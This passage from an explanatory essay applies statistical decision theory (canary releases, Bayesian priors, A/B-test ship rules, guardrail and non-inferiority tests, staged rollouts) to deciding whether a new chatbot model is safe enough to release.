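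Replaying old conversations through the new model before release can also inform the prior. OpenAI's replays usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly, so a predicted rise should considerably increase the prior probability of harm. But some forecasts were far too low, so a predicted fall is a poor reason for a narrow, optimistic prior.

Evidence can also come from other products. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) proposes judging the rate of side effects in a current drug trial against relevant data from outside the trial. A chatbot developer could do the same with other companies' failure rates, if those companies published them using the same definitions.

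### Rules built for revenue

Most of the theory on deciding whether to ship comes from companies trying to increase revenue or usage. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, asked what p-value eBay should require before adopting a new feature. The p-value here is the chance of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the feature makes no difference. They assumed that eBay gains the true change in revenue if it ships a feature and gains nothing otherwise.

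In eBay's tests from 2016, the average feature changed revenue by an estimated −0.02%. For a test of typical precision, the best cut-off for shipping was a measured gain of 0.04%, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.45, so the conventional 0.05 was far too strict. If the average effect is exactly zero, the best cut-off is a p-value of 0.5, because gains are as likely as losses and a wrong decision about a tiny effect loses little revenue.

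Goldberg and Johndrow derived an exact best cut-off for the measured effect, −μσ²/s², when true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance s² and are measured with error variance σ². A company whose features usually do harm should therefore require a larger measured benefit before shipping, and a larger one still if its tests are noisy.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for any prior and any measure of value that rises with the effect, shipping when the expected value is positive is the same as shipping when the p-value is below some cut-off. A company can therefore keep its existing software and change only the cut-off. For one programme of tests at Netflix, a cut-off of 0.05 would be right only if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains, or if shipping a feature cost as much as a year's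 work by several engineers.

The equivalence also holds for counts of rare failures. More failures always make a high rate more probable, so any rule that compares expected losses amounts to a cut-off on the count, and every count has a p-value. In the canary with L = 20, the cut-off of seven failures corresponds to a p-value of 0.24.

But the conventional 0.05 threshold has the opposite effect in a test for harm. Netflix requires p < 0.05 for a gain, so it adopts a new version only if there is strong evidence that it is better. A chatbot developer that rolls back only at p < 0.05 for harm keeps the new model unless there is strong evidence against it. In the canary, that rule sets the cut-off at ten failures. With a 10% prior, ten is the right cut-off only if L is between 1.3 and 2.6, meaning that a missed doubling is 1.3 to 2.6 times as bad as a needless delay.

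Goldberg and Johndrow also considered teams that modify a failed feature and test it again. At eBay, 99% of features had at most nine tests, and 0.45 divided by nine is 0.05, which may partly explain why such a strict threshold is still used. Their solution is to combine the results of all the tests if the modifications made no real difference. The same problem arises with canaries. Suppose engineers adjust the model after its eight failures and run a second canary of the same size, which has six failures, below the cut-off. If the adjustment did nothing, the two canaries together have 14 failures with 10 expected. The posterior odds are then 0.08, and the company should still roll back.

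### Harms that are rare and severe

The revenue rules let gains offset losses. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) combines the effects on several measures in a weighted sum and recommends launching a change if that has a lower expected loss than rolling back. A large enough rise in user satisfaction can then outweigh any number of dangerous replies. Only the weights prevent this, so the company has to set them as carefully as it sets L. It may also want a fixed limit on some failures, regardless of the other measures.

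Sudijono and colleagues maximise the total return over many tests, which lets a good feature make up for a bad one. They note that most false positives in their setting have small effects. But a later improvement doesn't make up for a death caused by an earlier release, and the people who benefit are often not the people harmed.

Failures also differ in severity. Suppose one failure in 1,000 is 10,000 times as bad as the others. The average failure is then about 11 times as bad as a typical one, so L rises from 20 to about 230 and the canary's cut-off falls from seven failures to three. There is a 99.2% chance that the eight failures in the canary include none of the severe kind. The company therefore has to estimate average severity from other evidence, because a rule based on the observed failures will usually be too lenient.

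The size of the change can also have a heavy tail. Revenue effects at eBay had far more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, so Goldberg and Johndrow used a heavier-tailed prior, which pulls extreme results less strongly toward the prior mean. The gamma prior with weight 4 pulls them too strongly. If the canary has 50 failures when 5 were expected, this prior gives an estimate of 6 times the old rate instead of 10. The company would roll back either way, but it would underestimate how many people the model had harmed. Adding a small separate probability of a gross fault to the prior corrects this.

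Sudijono and colleagues advise against using their method for changes that don't resemble past ones. A model with a new architecture or a new kind of training may be such a change. They also warn that optimising short-term metrics can harm users.

### Stopping when the expected loss is small

Another popular rule is to end a test when the expected loss from choosing the version that looks better falls below a tolerance, ε. According to Schultzberg and Frånberg, the testing-software company VWO introduced this rule with a default tolerance of 0.02, in the units of the test's metric.

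That default tolerance would be useless for rare failures. If the test measures the share of conversations that fail, and the prior gives every share from 0 to 100% the same probability, the company would stop the test after about 25 failure-free conversations in each arm. The tolerance has to be a small fraction of the old failure rate.

The rule also doesn't limit false alarms. It failed to do so when Maharaj and colleagues tried it with uninformative priors on their simulated tests between identical versions, though they stress that Bayesian methods aren't designed for this. They also caution that the performance of such methods is sensitive to the choice of prior.

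In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulations, the expected-loss rule chose the new version in half of the tests where the two versions were identical. A rule based on the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio averaged over the possible effect sizes, chose it in about 2% of those tests. When there was a real difference, the expected-loss rule stopped after an average of 85 users per arm, compared with about 500 for the Bayes factor rule.

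When the total losses from wrong decisions were compared, expected-loss stopping did best if shipping a change with no effect carried no loss. Once that loss exceeded about 2% of a typical real effect, a lenient Bayes factor rule did better. A new chatbot model costs a lot to deploy and can introduce failures that nobody is counting, so a developer should be wary of an expected-loss rule that ignores the expense and the risk.

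Expected loss is more useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. *Neutral Is Not Free*, a 2026 paper on changes whose tests show no clear effect, counts possible harm but not possible gains. It proposes blocking a launch if the expected harm is above one threshold, sending it for review if the harm is above a lower one, and otherwise launching. A company can also set a margin of harm it will tolerate and count only the harm beyond it.

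This rule is harder to pass when the data are noisy. Suppose the company expects five failures in the canary and sees five, and the prior has mean 1 and weight 4. The best estimate is no change, but the rate may still have risen, and the expected harm is 13% of the old failure rate. With 50 failures expected and 50 seen, the expected harm is 5%. A threshold of 10% would stop the smaller canary and pass the larger one. If the company instead launches whenever the confidence interval for the change includes zero, a small, noisy test is easier to pass.

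### Whether to wait for more data

Besides releasing or rolling back, the company can often keep the canary running. Sudijono and colleagues note that their framework leaves out this option. Schultzberg and Frånberg include it by comparing, at each look at the data, the loss from shipping, the loss from withdrawing, and the loss from collecting a little more data and then making the best decision. The company then has two cut-offs instead of one. It ships when the probability of harm is very low, withdraws when it is high, and keeps the canary running in between.

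The next table shows the options after eight failures, when the probability of a doubling is 16%. It assumes 10 million conversations a day, a model that would stay in use for 90 days and a loss ratio of 20. It also assumes that, after any wait, the company chooses the option with the lower expected loss. The expected loss includes lost improvements, converted into failures.

| What the company does | Expected cost, in failures | Excess failures before the next decision, if the rate has doubled |
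|---|---|---|
| Releases the model for 90 days | 1,380 | 9,000 |
| Withdraws it for good | 360 | 0 |
| Gives it to 99% of users for 5 days, with a 1% holdout | 340 | 495 |
| Continues the 1% canary for 5 days | 240 | 5 |
| Expands the canary to 10% for 1 day | 130 | 10 |
| Expands the canary to 10% for 5 days | 28 | 50 |

If the company had to choose between release and withdrawal, it should withdraw. But there is an 84% chance that the model is harmless, so withdrawing it permanently risks a large loss when a few more days of testing would probably show whether it is. Expanding the canary has an even lower expected loss because it collects evidence ten times faster. A company that has already released the model can get the same benefit by keeping 10% of users on it and moving the rest back to the old one, which has a much lower expected loss than waiting for a result from the holdout.

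These figures assume that the new model is at most twice as bad and that failures are independent. They also depend on the value of the improvements. If the failures are deaths, the company may refuse to risk 50 of them to find out whether it can release a slightly better model. That is a reason to set a higher loss ratio. If the ratio is high enough, withdrawing the model immediately has the lowest expected loss.

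More data isn't always worth the delay. If the canary had produced only two failures, the probability of a doubling would be 0.3%. The expected loss would then be 26 failures for releasing at once, 43 for another five days at 1%, and about 17 for one day at 10%.

The alarm threshold of 20, which limits false alarms in continuous monitoring, is too high for some actions. If the prior probability of harm is 10%, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises it to 69%. That clearly justifies withdrawing the model, but the company should have stopped expanding its release long before then. It can set separate, lower thresholds for reading transcripts and for reducing the model's share of traffic. *Monitoring Adverse Events* similarly sets separate boundaries for decisions about a drug trial, including one for sending the regulator a safety report.

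### When one failure should decide

For failures that already occur under the old model, a single case is weak evidence that the new model is worse. Kaur shows that when failures are very rare, one failure at most doubles the odds that the rate has doubled, however many conversations the company tested. If the company initially put the probability of a doubled rate at 10%, one failure would raise it to at most 18%.

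The calculation is different if the question is whether the model can do something at all, such as give workable instructions for a biological weapon. A failure that testers can reproduce is then very strong evidence. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the testing procedure would wrongly report such a failure. Suppose the company thought there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that the new model had this ability, and its reviewers had a 1-in-1,000 chance of confirming a false case. One confirmed case would raise the probability to about 50%, which is ample reason to withdraw the model given the size of the harm.

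If the loss ratio is a million and the prior is 1 in 1,000, τ is about 0.001, so the company needs evidence that cuts the odds a thousandfold before it releases the model. A canary release can't provide that evidence, because even a model with the ability would rarely receive a request that reveals it. The evidence has to come from adversarial testing, using methods the company has shown to work on a model known to have the ability.

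A rollback helps only if the old model is safer. After a confirmed case, the company should try the same request on the old model before it relies on a rollback. If the old model also complies, the company has to block such requests for both models or take both offline.

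## What can a ship decision based only on direction justify?

Suppose a company gives the old and new models 200,000 conversations each and finds four failures with the old model and three with the new one. It could reasonably choose the new model if it has to decide today, has no other reason to expect harm, and considers wrongly switching to the new model as bad as wrongly keeping the old one.

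The company could also truthfully say that it detected no harm, but a test this small would rarely detect any. It can't say that it has ruled out a large rise in the failure rate. Even if the new model failed 3.4 times as often as the old one, it would account for three or fewer of the seven failures 5% of the time.

With a hundred times as much traffic and the same proportions, the old model would have 400 failures and the new one 300. All three claims would then hold, and the data would rule out any rise in failures. A company that decides on direction alone would ship after either result, 4 against 3 or 400 against 300, because the new model looks better, or at least no worse.

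### The case for following the better result

Some economists who study medical trials defend decisions based only on direction. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, recommend choosing whichever treatment had the better average result, which they call the empirical success rule. They discuss a trial in which 19 of 99 patients died on a new drug combination and 25 of 100 on standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial's researchers reported no benefit. But a doctor still has to prescribe something, and requiring significance means choosing standard care whenever the evidence is weak.

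Their argument rests on regret, the expected loss from sometimes choosing the worse treatment. It equals the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the difference between the treatments. If the true difference is δ and the trial measures it with standard error σ, the empirical success rule has a regret of about

**δ × Φ(−δ/σ),**

where Φ(−δ/σ) is the chance that the result points the wrong way. When δ is small, mistakes are common but cost little. When it is large, they are costly but rare. Regret peaks at δ = 0.75σ, where the rule is wrong 22.6% of the time and the regret is 0.17σ.

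With 100 patients per arm and death rates near one half, σ is about 7 percentage points, so the maximum regret is 1.2 points. Manski and Tetenov get the same figure from an exact calculation. If doctors adopt the new treatment only when it is significantly better, the maximum regret is 7.1 points, because they often reject a treatment that would have saved many lives. Under that rule, they would need about 4,000 patients per arm to do as well as the empirical success rule does with 100.

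A minimax-regret rule makes the maximum regret as small as possible. For binary outcomes, such as death or survival, and arms of equal size, Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, proved that no rule has a smaller maximum regret than the empirical success rule. The empirical success rule needs no prior, which is useful for a company with few past releases to learn from.

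### Where the defence fails for rare harms

The guarantee covers every possible failure rate from 0 to 100%, and the worst case is near 50%. With 200,000 conversations per arm, it limits the average loss to 27 failures per 100,000 conversations. That limit is correct but almost useless here, because the old model fails only once per 100,000 conversations.

If the company considers only new failure rates close to the old one, the worst case for a test of this size is roughly a doubling. The new model would then look no worse 27% of the time, and the directional rule would ship it. At 10 million conversations a day, a doubling would cause 9,000 excess failures over 90 days, so the expected excess under the rule is about 2,400.

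Stoye also found that the best rule can differ substantially from the empirical success rule when samples are small or the trial is split less evenly. For example, a 1% canary has about 20,000 conversations after five hours, and its most likely number of failures is zero whichever model is safer. Even if the new model has doubled the failure rate, it has a 67% chance of showing no failures, while the old model's much larger arm will almost certainly contain some. The smaller arm therefore usually looks safer at this stage just because it is small.

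The assumption that the two mistakes are equally bad is easier to defend. If only failures matter, a failure caused by shipping a worse model is no worse than one allowed by keeping a worse old model. A company that disagrees can weight the two mistakes differently, as Tetenov (2009) does in *Statistical Treatment Choice Based on Asymmetric Minimax Regret Criteria*. If regret from a bad adoption counts three times as much as regret from a missed good one, the new treatment has to pass a test at the 34% level, according to Tetenov (2014) in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*. The usual 5% level requires a weight of 102. The same calculation with a weight of 20 gives a level of about 14%, so the new model would have to look safer by 1.1 standard errors.

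Manski and Tetenov assume that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's. They defend treating the two options equally only when the treatments are carefully chosen and the trial has no financial conflict of interest and reports every outcome that matters to patients. A chatbot company rarely meets these conditions. Its model's failures are concentrated among a few users, it earns money from releases, and it may not measure the harm that matters, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

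The financial conflict can also change which models reach the test. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) models people who propose innovations they know are worthless, since these might still pass a lenient test. To deter them, the regulator must keep a worthless innovation's chance of approval below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. Tetenov estimates this ratio at 14.9% for a typical drug, from a trial cost of $119.2 million and a profit of $802 million.

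An A/B test costs a chatbot company far less relative to the value of a release, so by this argument the standard should be much stricter. The argument is weakened by the fact that most teams sincerely believe their model is better. It applies better when a team can cheaply submit many variants and wait for one to pass.

### How often the direction is wrong

The 27% comes from adding up every way in which the new model can have no more failures than the old one. If X₀ and X₁ are the failures in the old and new arms, the chance is

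**Σ P(X₀ = k) × P(X₁ ≤ k),**

summed over all values of k. With equal arms and averages of 2 and 4, the new model has fewer failures in 15% of tests and ties with the old one in 12%.

A harmless model would also fail this check often. If both averages are 2, the new model looks no worse only 60% of the time. That is 2.2 times as often as a model that doubles the rate. A company that began with a 10% probability of a doubling should therefore lower it to about 5% if the new model passes, which is useful evidence but far from proof that the rate hasn't doubled.

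More traffic quickly reduces the chance of missing a large change. With 500,000 conversations per arm, a model that doubles the failure rate looks no worse than the current one in 12% of tests, and with 1.8 million per arm, in 0.8%. Small changes need far more traffic. With 200,000 conversations per arm, a 10% rise looks no worse in 56% of tests, about as often as no change would. Even in a one-week test with 35 million per arm, it looks no worse 10% of the time. OpenAI's replays were likewise close to chance on small changes.

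*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two related errors in published research. A Type S error is a statistically significant result with the wrong sign, and a Type M error is one that exaggerates the size of the effect. The paper's main example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for other parents. Other research suggests any real difference is well under one percentage point. If it is 0.1 points, a significant result from a study of this size has the wrong sign 46% of the time and overstates the size of the difference 77-fold on average.

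When a test has 80% power, significant results with the wrong sign (sign errors) practically never happen. Gelman and Carlin find that sign errors become common when power drops below about 10%. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) similarly concludes that they are very unlikely when power is above 30%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applies the same calculation to comparisons of language-processing models and finds that sign errors become reasonably likely in underpowered experiments.

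A company that decides on direction alone will make sign errors more often than these figures suggest, because it also acts on results that aren't significant. In the test with averages of 2 and 4, the new model looks significantly safer only about 0.1% of the time, but it has fewer failures 15% of the time. For the study of parents, Gelman and Carlin calculate that a nonsignificant result would have the wrong sign 49% of the time if the true difference were 0.1 points.

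### The average model that passes

Even a very noisy test can be worth running, but the effect of a directional rule over many releases depends on the models that teams submit. In a hypothetical pool of updates, a third halve the failure rate, a third leave it unchanged and a third double it. If two failures are expected under the old model, these updates pass 82%, 60% and 27% of the time, respectively. The average failure rate is 17% higher than the old model's across the whole pool, but 8% lower among the updates that pass.

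Now suppose improvements are rarer, so that 10% of updates halve the failure rate, 60% leave it unchanged and 30% double it. The average update that passes then has a failure rate about 8% higher than its predecessor's. If every test has the same expected count, the expected failure rate roughly doubles after ten such releases, although each model looked no worse than the one before. With a one-week test, the same directional rule and pool of updates would give an average shipped model with a failure rate 12% lower than its predecessor's, because the test would include more traffic.

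Because of the winner's curse, the company's records would not show the deterioration. Among updates that double the failure rate and still pass the small test, the new model has on average about one fewer failure in that test than the old one. A prior corrects this only partly, according to Schultzberg and Frånberg, and an over-optimistic one can make it worse.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that calculating sign errors is less useful than testing against a minimum effect. Such a test checks whether the effect is larger than some amount that matters, rather than whether it differs from zero. For a safety decision, this means choosing how large a rise in the failure rate to tolerate.

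### Showing harm and ruling it out

At web companies, a guardrail metric is one that a change is not supposed to harm. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, describes two ways to test one at the music service Spotify. With an inferiority test, the company ships unless there is significant evidence of harm. With a non-inferiority test, it ships only if there is significant evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin it chose in advance.

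The table compares both tests with a directional rule, using a 5% significance level and a non-inferiority margin of 50%. The old model fails once in 100,000 conversations. The figures for the larger test are approximate.

| Conversations per arm | True change in the failure rate | Ships if the new model looks no worse | Ships unless harm is shown | Ships only if a 50% rise is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
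| 200,000 | None | 60% | 99% | 4% |
| 200,000 | 50% rise | 41% | 96% | 2% |
| 200,000 | Doubling | 27% | 91% | 1% |
| 7.5 million | None | 52% | 95% | 80% |
| 7.5 million | 50% rise | 0.3% | 13% | 5% |
| 7.5 million | Doubling | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the small test, the inferiority test is by far the most lenient. A company that ships because it "found no significant increase" is therefore being less careful than one that decides by the direction of the observed difference.

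With 7.5 million conversations per arm, the inferiority test works fairly well, while the directional rule blocks almost half of harmless updates. Inferiority and non-inferiority tests differ mainly when there is too little data, in which case the company ships under an inferiority test and waits under a non-inferiority test. Schultzberg notes that inferiority tests are easy to adopt because adding them doesn't change the planned size of an experiment. He considers non-inferiority tests the better protection but recommends the simpler inferiority tests to beginners as much better than no guardrail. At Spotify, almost all teams move to non-inferiority tests within a year.

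### Spotify's decision rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule behind Spotify's shipping recommendations. The platform recommends shipping a change only if it meets four conditions:

- at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better;
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior;
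- no metric is significantly worse;
- no check on the experiment itself fails, such as the check that each arm received its planned share of users.

A change has several chances to appear to improve a success metric by luck, so Spotify tests each of the S success metrics at α/S to keep the overall false positive rate at or below α. Guardrails don't need this correction for multiple tests, because a change must pass all of them. If one guardrail has worsened by the full margin, the change will pass that guardrail's test at most a fraction α of the time.

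With guardrails, the danger is that a harmless change fails one of them by bad luck. Ten independent guardrails with 80% power each would all pass only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To keep the overall chance of blocking a good change below β, Schultzberg and colleagues limit the chance of a miss in each test to

**β* = (β − α₋)/[(1 − α₋)(G + 1)],**

where G is the number of guardrails and α₋ is the total false alarm rate for the tests in the last two conditions. With 20 kinds of failure as guardrails, β = 20% and α₋ = 1%, each test needs 99.1% power and about 2.6 times the traffic.

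Spotify's own summary, *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, describes these power corrections as surprisingly absent from the literature on online experiments. A chatbot developer that tracks 20 kinds of failure can't avoid the issue by deciding on direction alone. With two failures of each kind expected in each group, a harmless model would look no worse on all 20 in only about one of every 24,000 tests. In practice the developer would have to excuse some of the bad results, and its error rate would then be unknown.

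The rule limits only the risk of shipping a model that is worse by more than the margin. With 10 million conversations a day and an old failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the old model fails about 100 times a day, so a 50% margin means accepting up to 50 more failures a day. Schultzberg thinks margins are useful mainly because they make teams state such trade-offs openly. Small harms add up over many releases, so the company should measure the margin from a fixed older model.

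### Traffic needed to rule out a 50% rise

Let M be the largest acceptable rate ratio, which is 1.5 for a 50% margin. If the two models are equally safe and each arm expects m failures, the logarithm of the measured ratio has a variance of about 2/m. To rule out M with a 5% error rate and 80% power, the company needs

**m = 2(1.645 + 0.842)²/(ln M)²,**

or about 75 expected failures per arm. At 1 failure in 100,000, this takes 7.5 million conversations per arm.

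| Rise to rule out | Expected failures per arm | Conversations, both arms | Days at 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 | 5 million | 0.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 15 million | 1.5 |
| 20% | 370 | 74 million | 7 |
| 10% | 1,360 | 270 million | 27 |

Ruling out a 50% rise takes 15 million conversations, only slightly more than the 12 million needed to detect one. If the new model halves the failure rate, about 3 million are enough, so a safety improvement of that size passes quickly. With 20 guardrails for equally common failures, the 15 million rises to 39 million, which is still less than a week's traffic for a large company.

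### When proof costs too much

Developers can reasonably object that this standard is impractical for rarer failures or smaller products. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, ruling out a 50% rise would take 1.5 billion conversations, or 150 days at 10 million a day. A company with 100,000 conversations a day would need the same 150 days for a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Waiting for proof would delay every release, including any safety improvements. In *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, Manski and Tetenov (2016) similarly criticise the designers of medical trials for choosing sample sizes by statistical power, which is at most loosely connected to choosing treatments well.

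The objection is strong against demanding proof before anyone uses the model. It is much weaker against a staged release, in which the company needs only enough evidence for the next step. Suppose it gives the new model 1% of users for two days, then 10% for two days, then 50% for two days. If both models fail once in 100,000 conversations and the counts come out as expected, the highest plausible rate ratio falls from 3.1 to 1.4 to 1.2. If the new model has in fact doubled the rate, the three stages cause 2, 20 and 100 excess failures, and the company would probably stop before the last. (It should compare the arms separately within each stage before combining the results, and allow for the repeated looks.)

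Manski's *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* studies a similar problem, in which a planner decides each period how to treat newly arrived patients. There is also a theoretical argument for moving people gradually. Under the empirical success rule, a single failure can switch every user from one model to the other. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) penalises the square of regret, which gives large losses more weight. The best rule under that criterion gives the new treatment to a share of people that depends on the strength of the evidence.

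For the 1-in-10-million failure, a staged release limits harm but provides little evidence. If the rate had doubled, a day at 10% release would add only 0.1 expected failures, but the company would probably see none whether or not the rate had doubled. Over 90 days of full release, a doubling would cause about 90 extra failures. The company may still decide that the new model is probably better, based on its tests before release and the record of more common failures, but it can't claim to have ruled out the harm.

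A staged release also depends on the company being able to return to the old model, which means keeping it running, noticing harm quickly and acting on it. Even then, withdrawing the new model can't undo a death it has caused. The company should therefore require stronger evidence as more people are exposed and as reversal becomes harder. The table applies this to the 1-in-100,000 failure, with 10 million conversations a day.

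| Act | What the company has to show | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Widening a canary from 1% to 10% | The new model is the better bet for the next few days, with no gross fault | Two days at 1% with about the expected two failures, which makes anything beyond a tripling unlikely |
| Full release with a holdout | Any rise is smaller than the margin, and a rollback works | 15 million evenly split conversations for a 50% margin, or 39 million for 20 kinds of failure, over at least a week |
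| Ending the holdout | Slow harm is also smaller than the margin | About 98 days of a 1% holdout if the harm takes 60 days to develop, and longer if failures cluster in a few users |
| Publishing a safety claim | Exactly what the claim states | For "at most 10% worse", 270 million evenly split conversations and grader errors measured for both models; for "no increase detected", the size and power of the test |
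| Irreversible exposure, such as publishing the model's weights | Harm is within a strict margin, and the model lacks catastrophic abilities | A non-inferiority result for each common failure, plus adversarial tests that have found such abilities in other models; a favourable direction is not enough |
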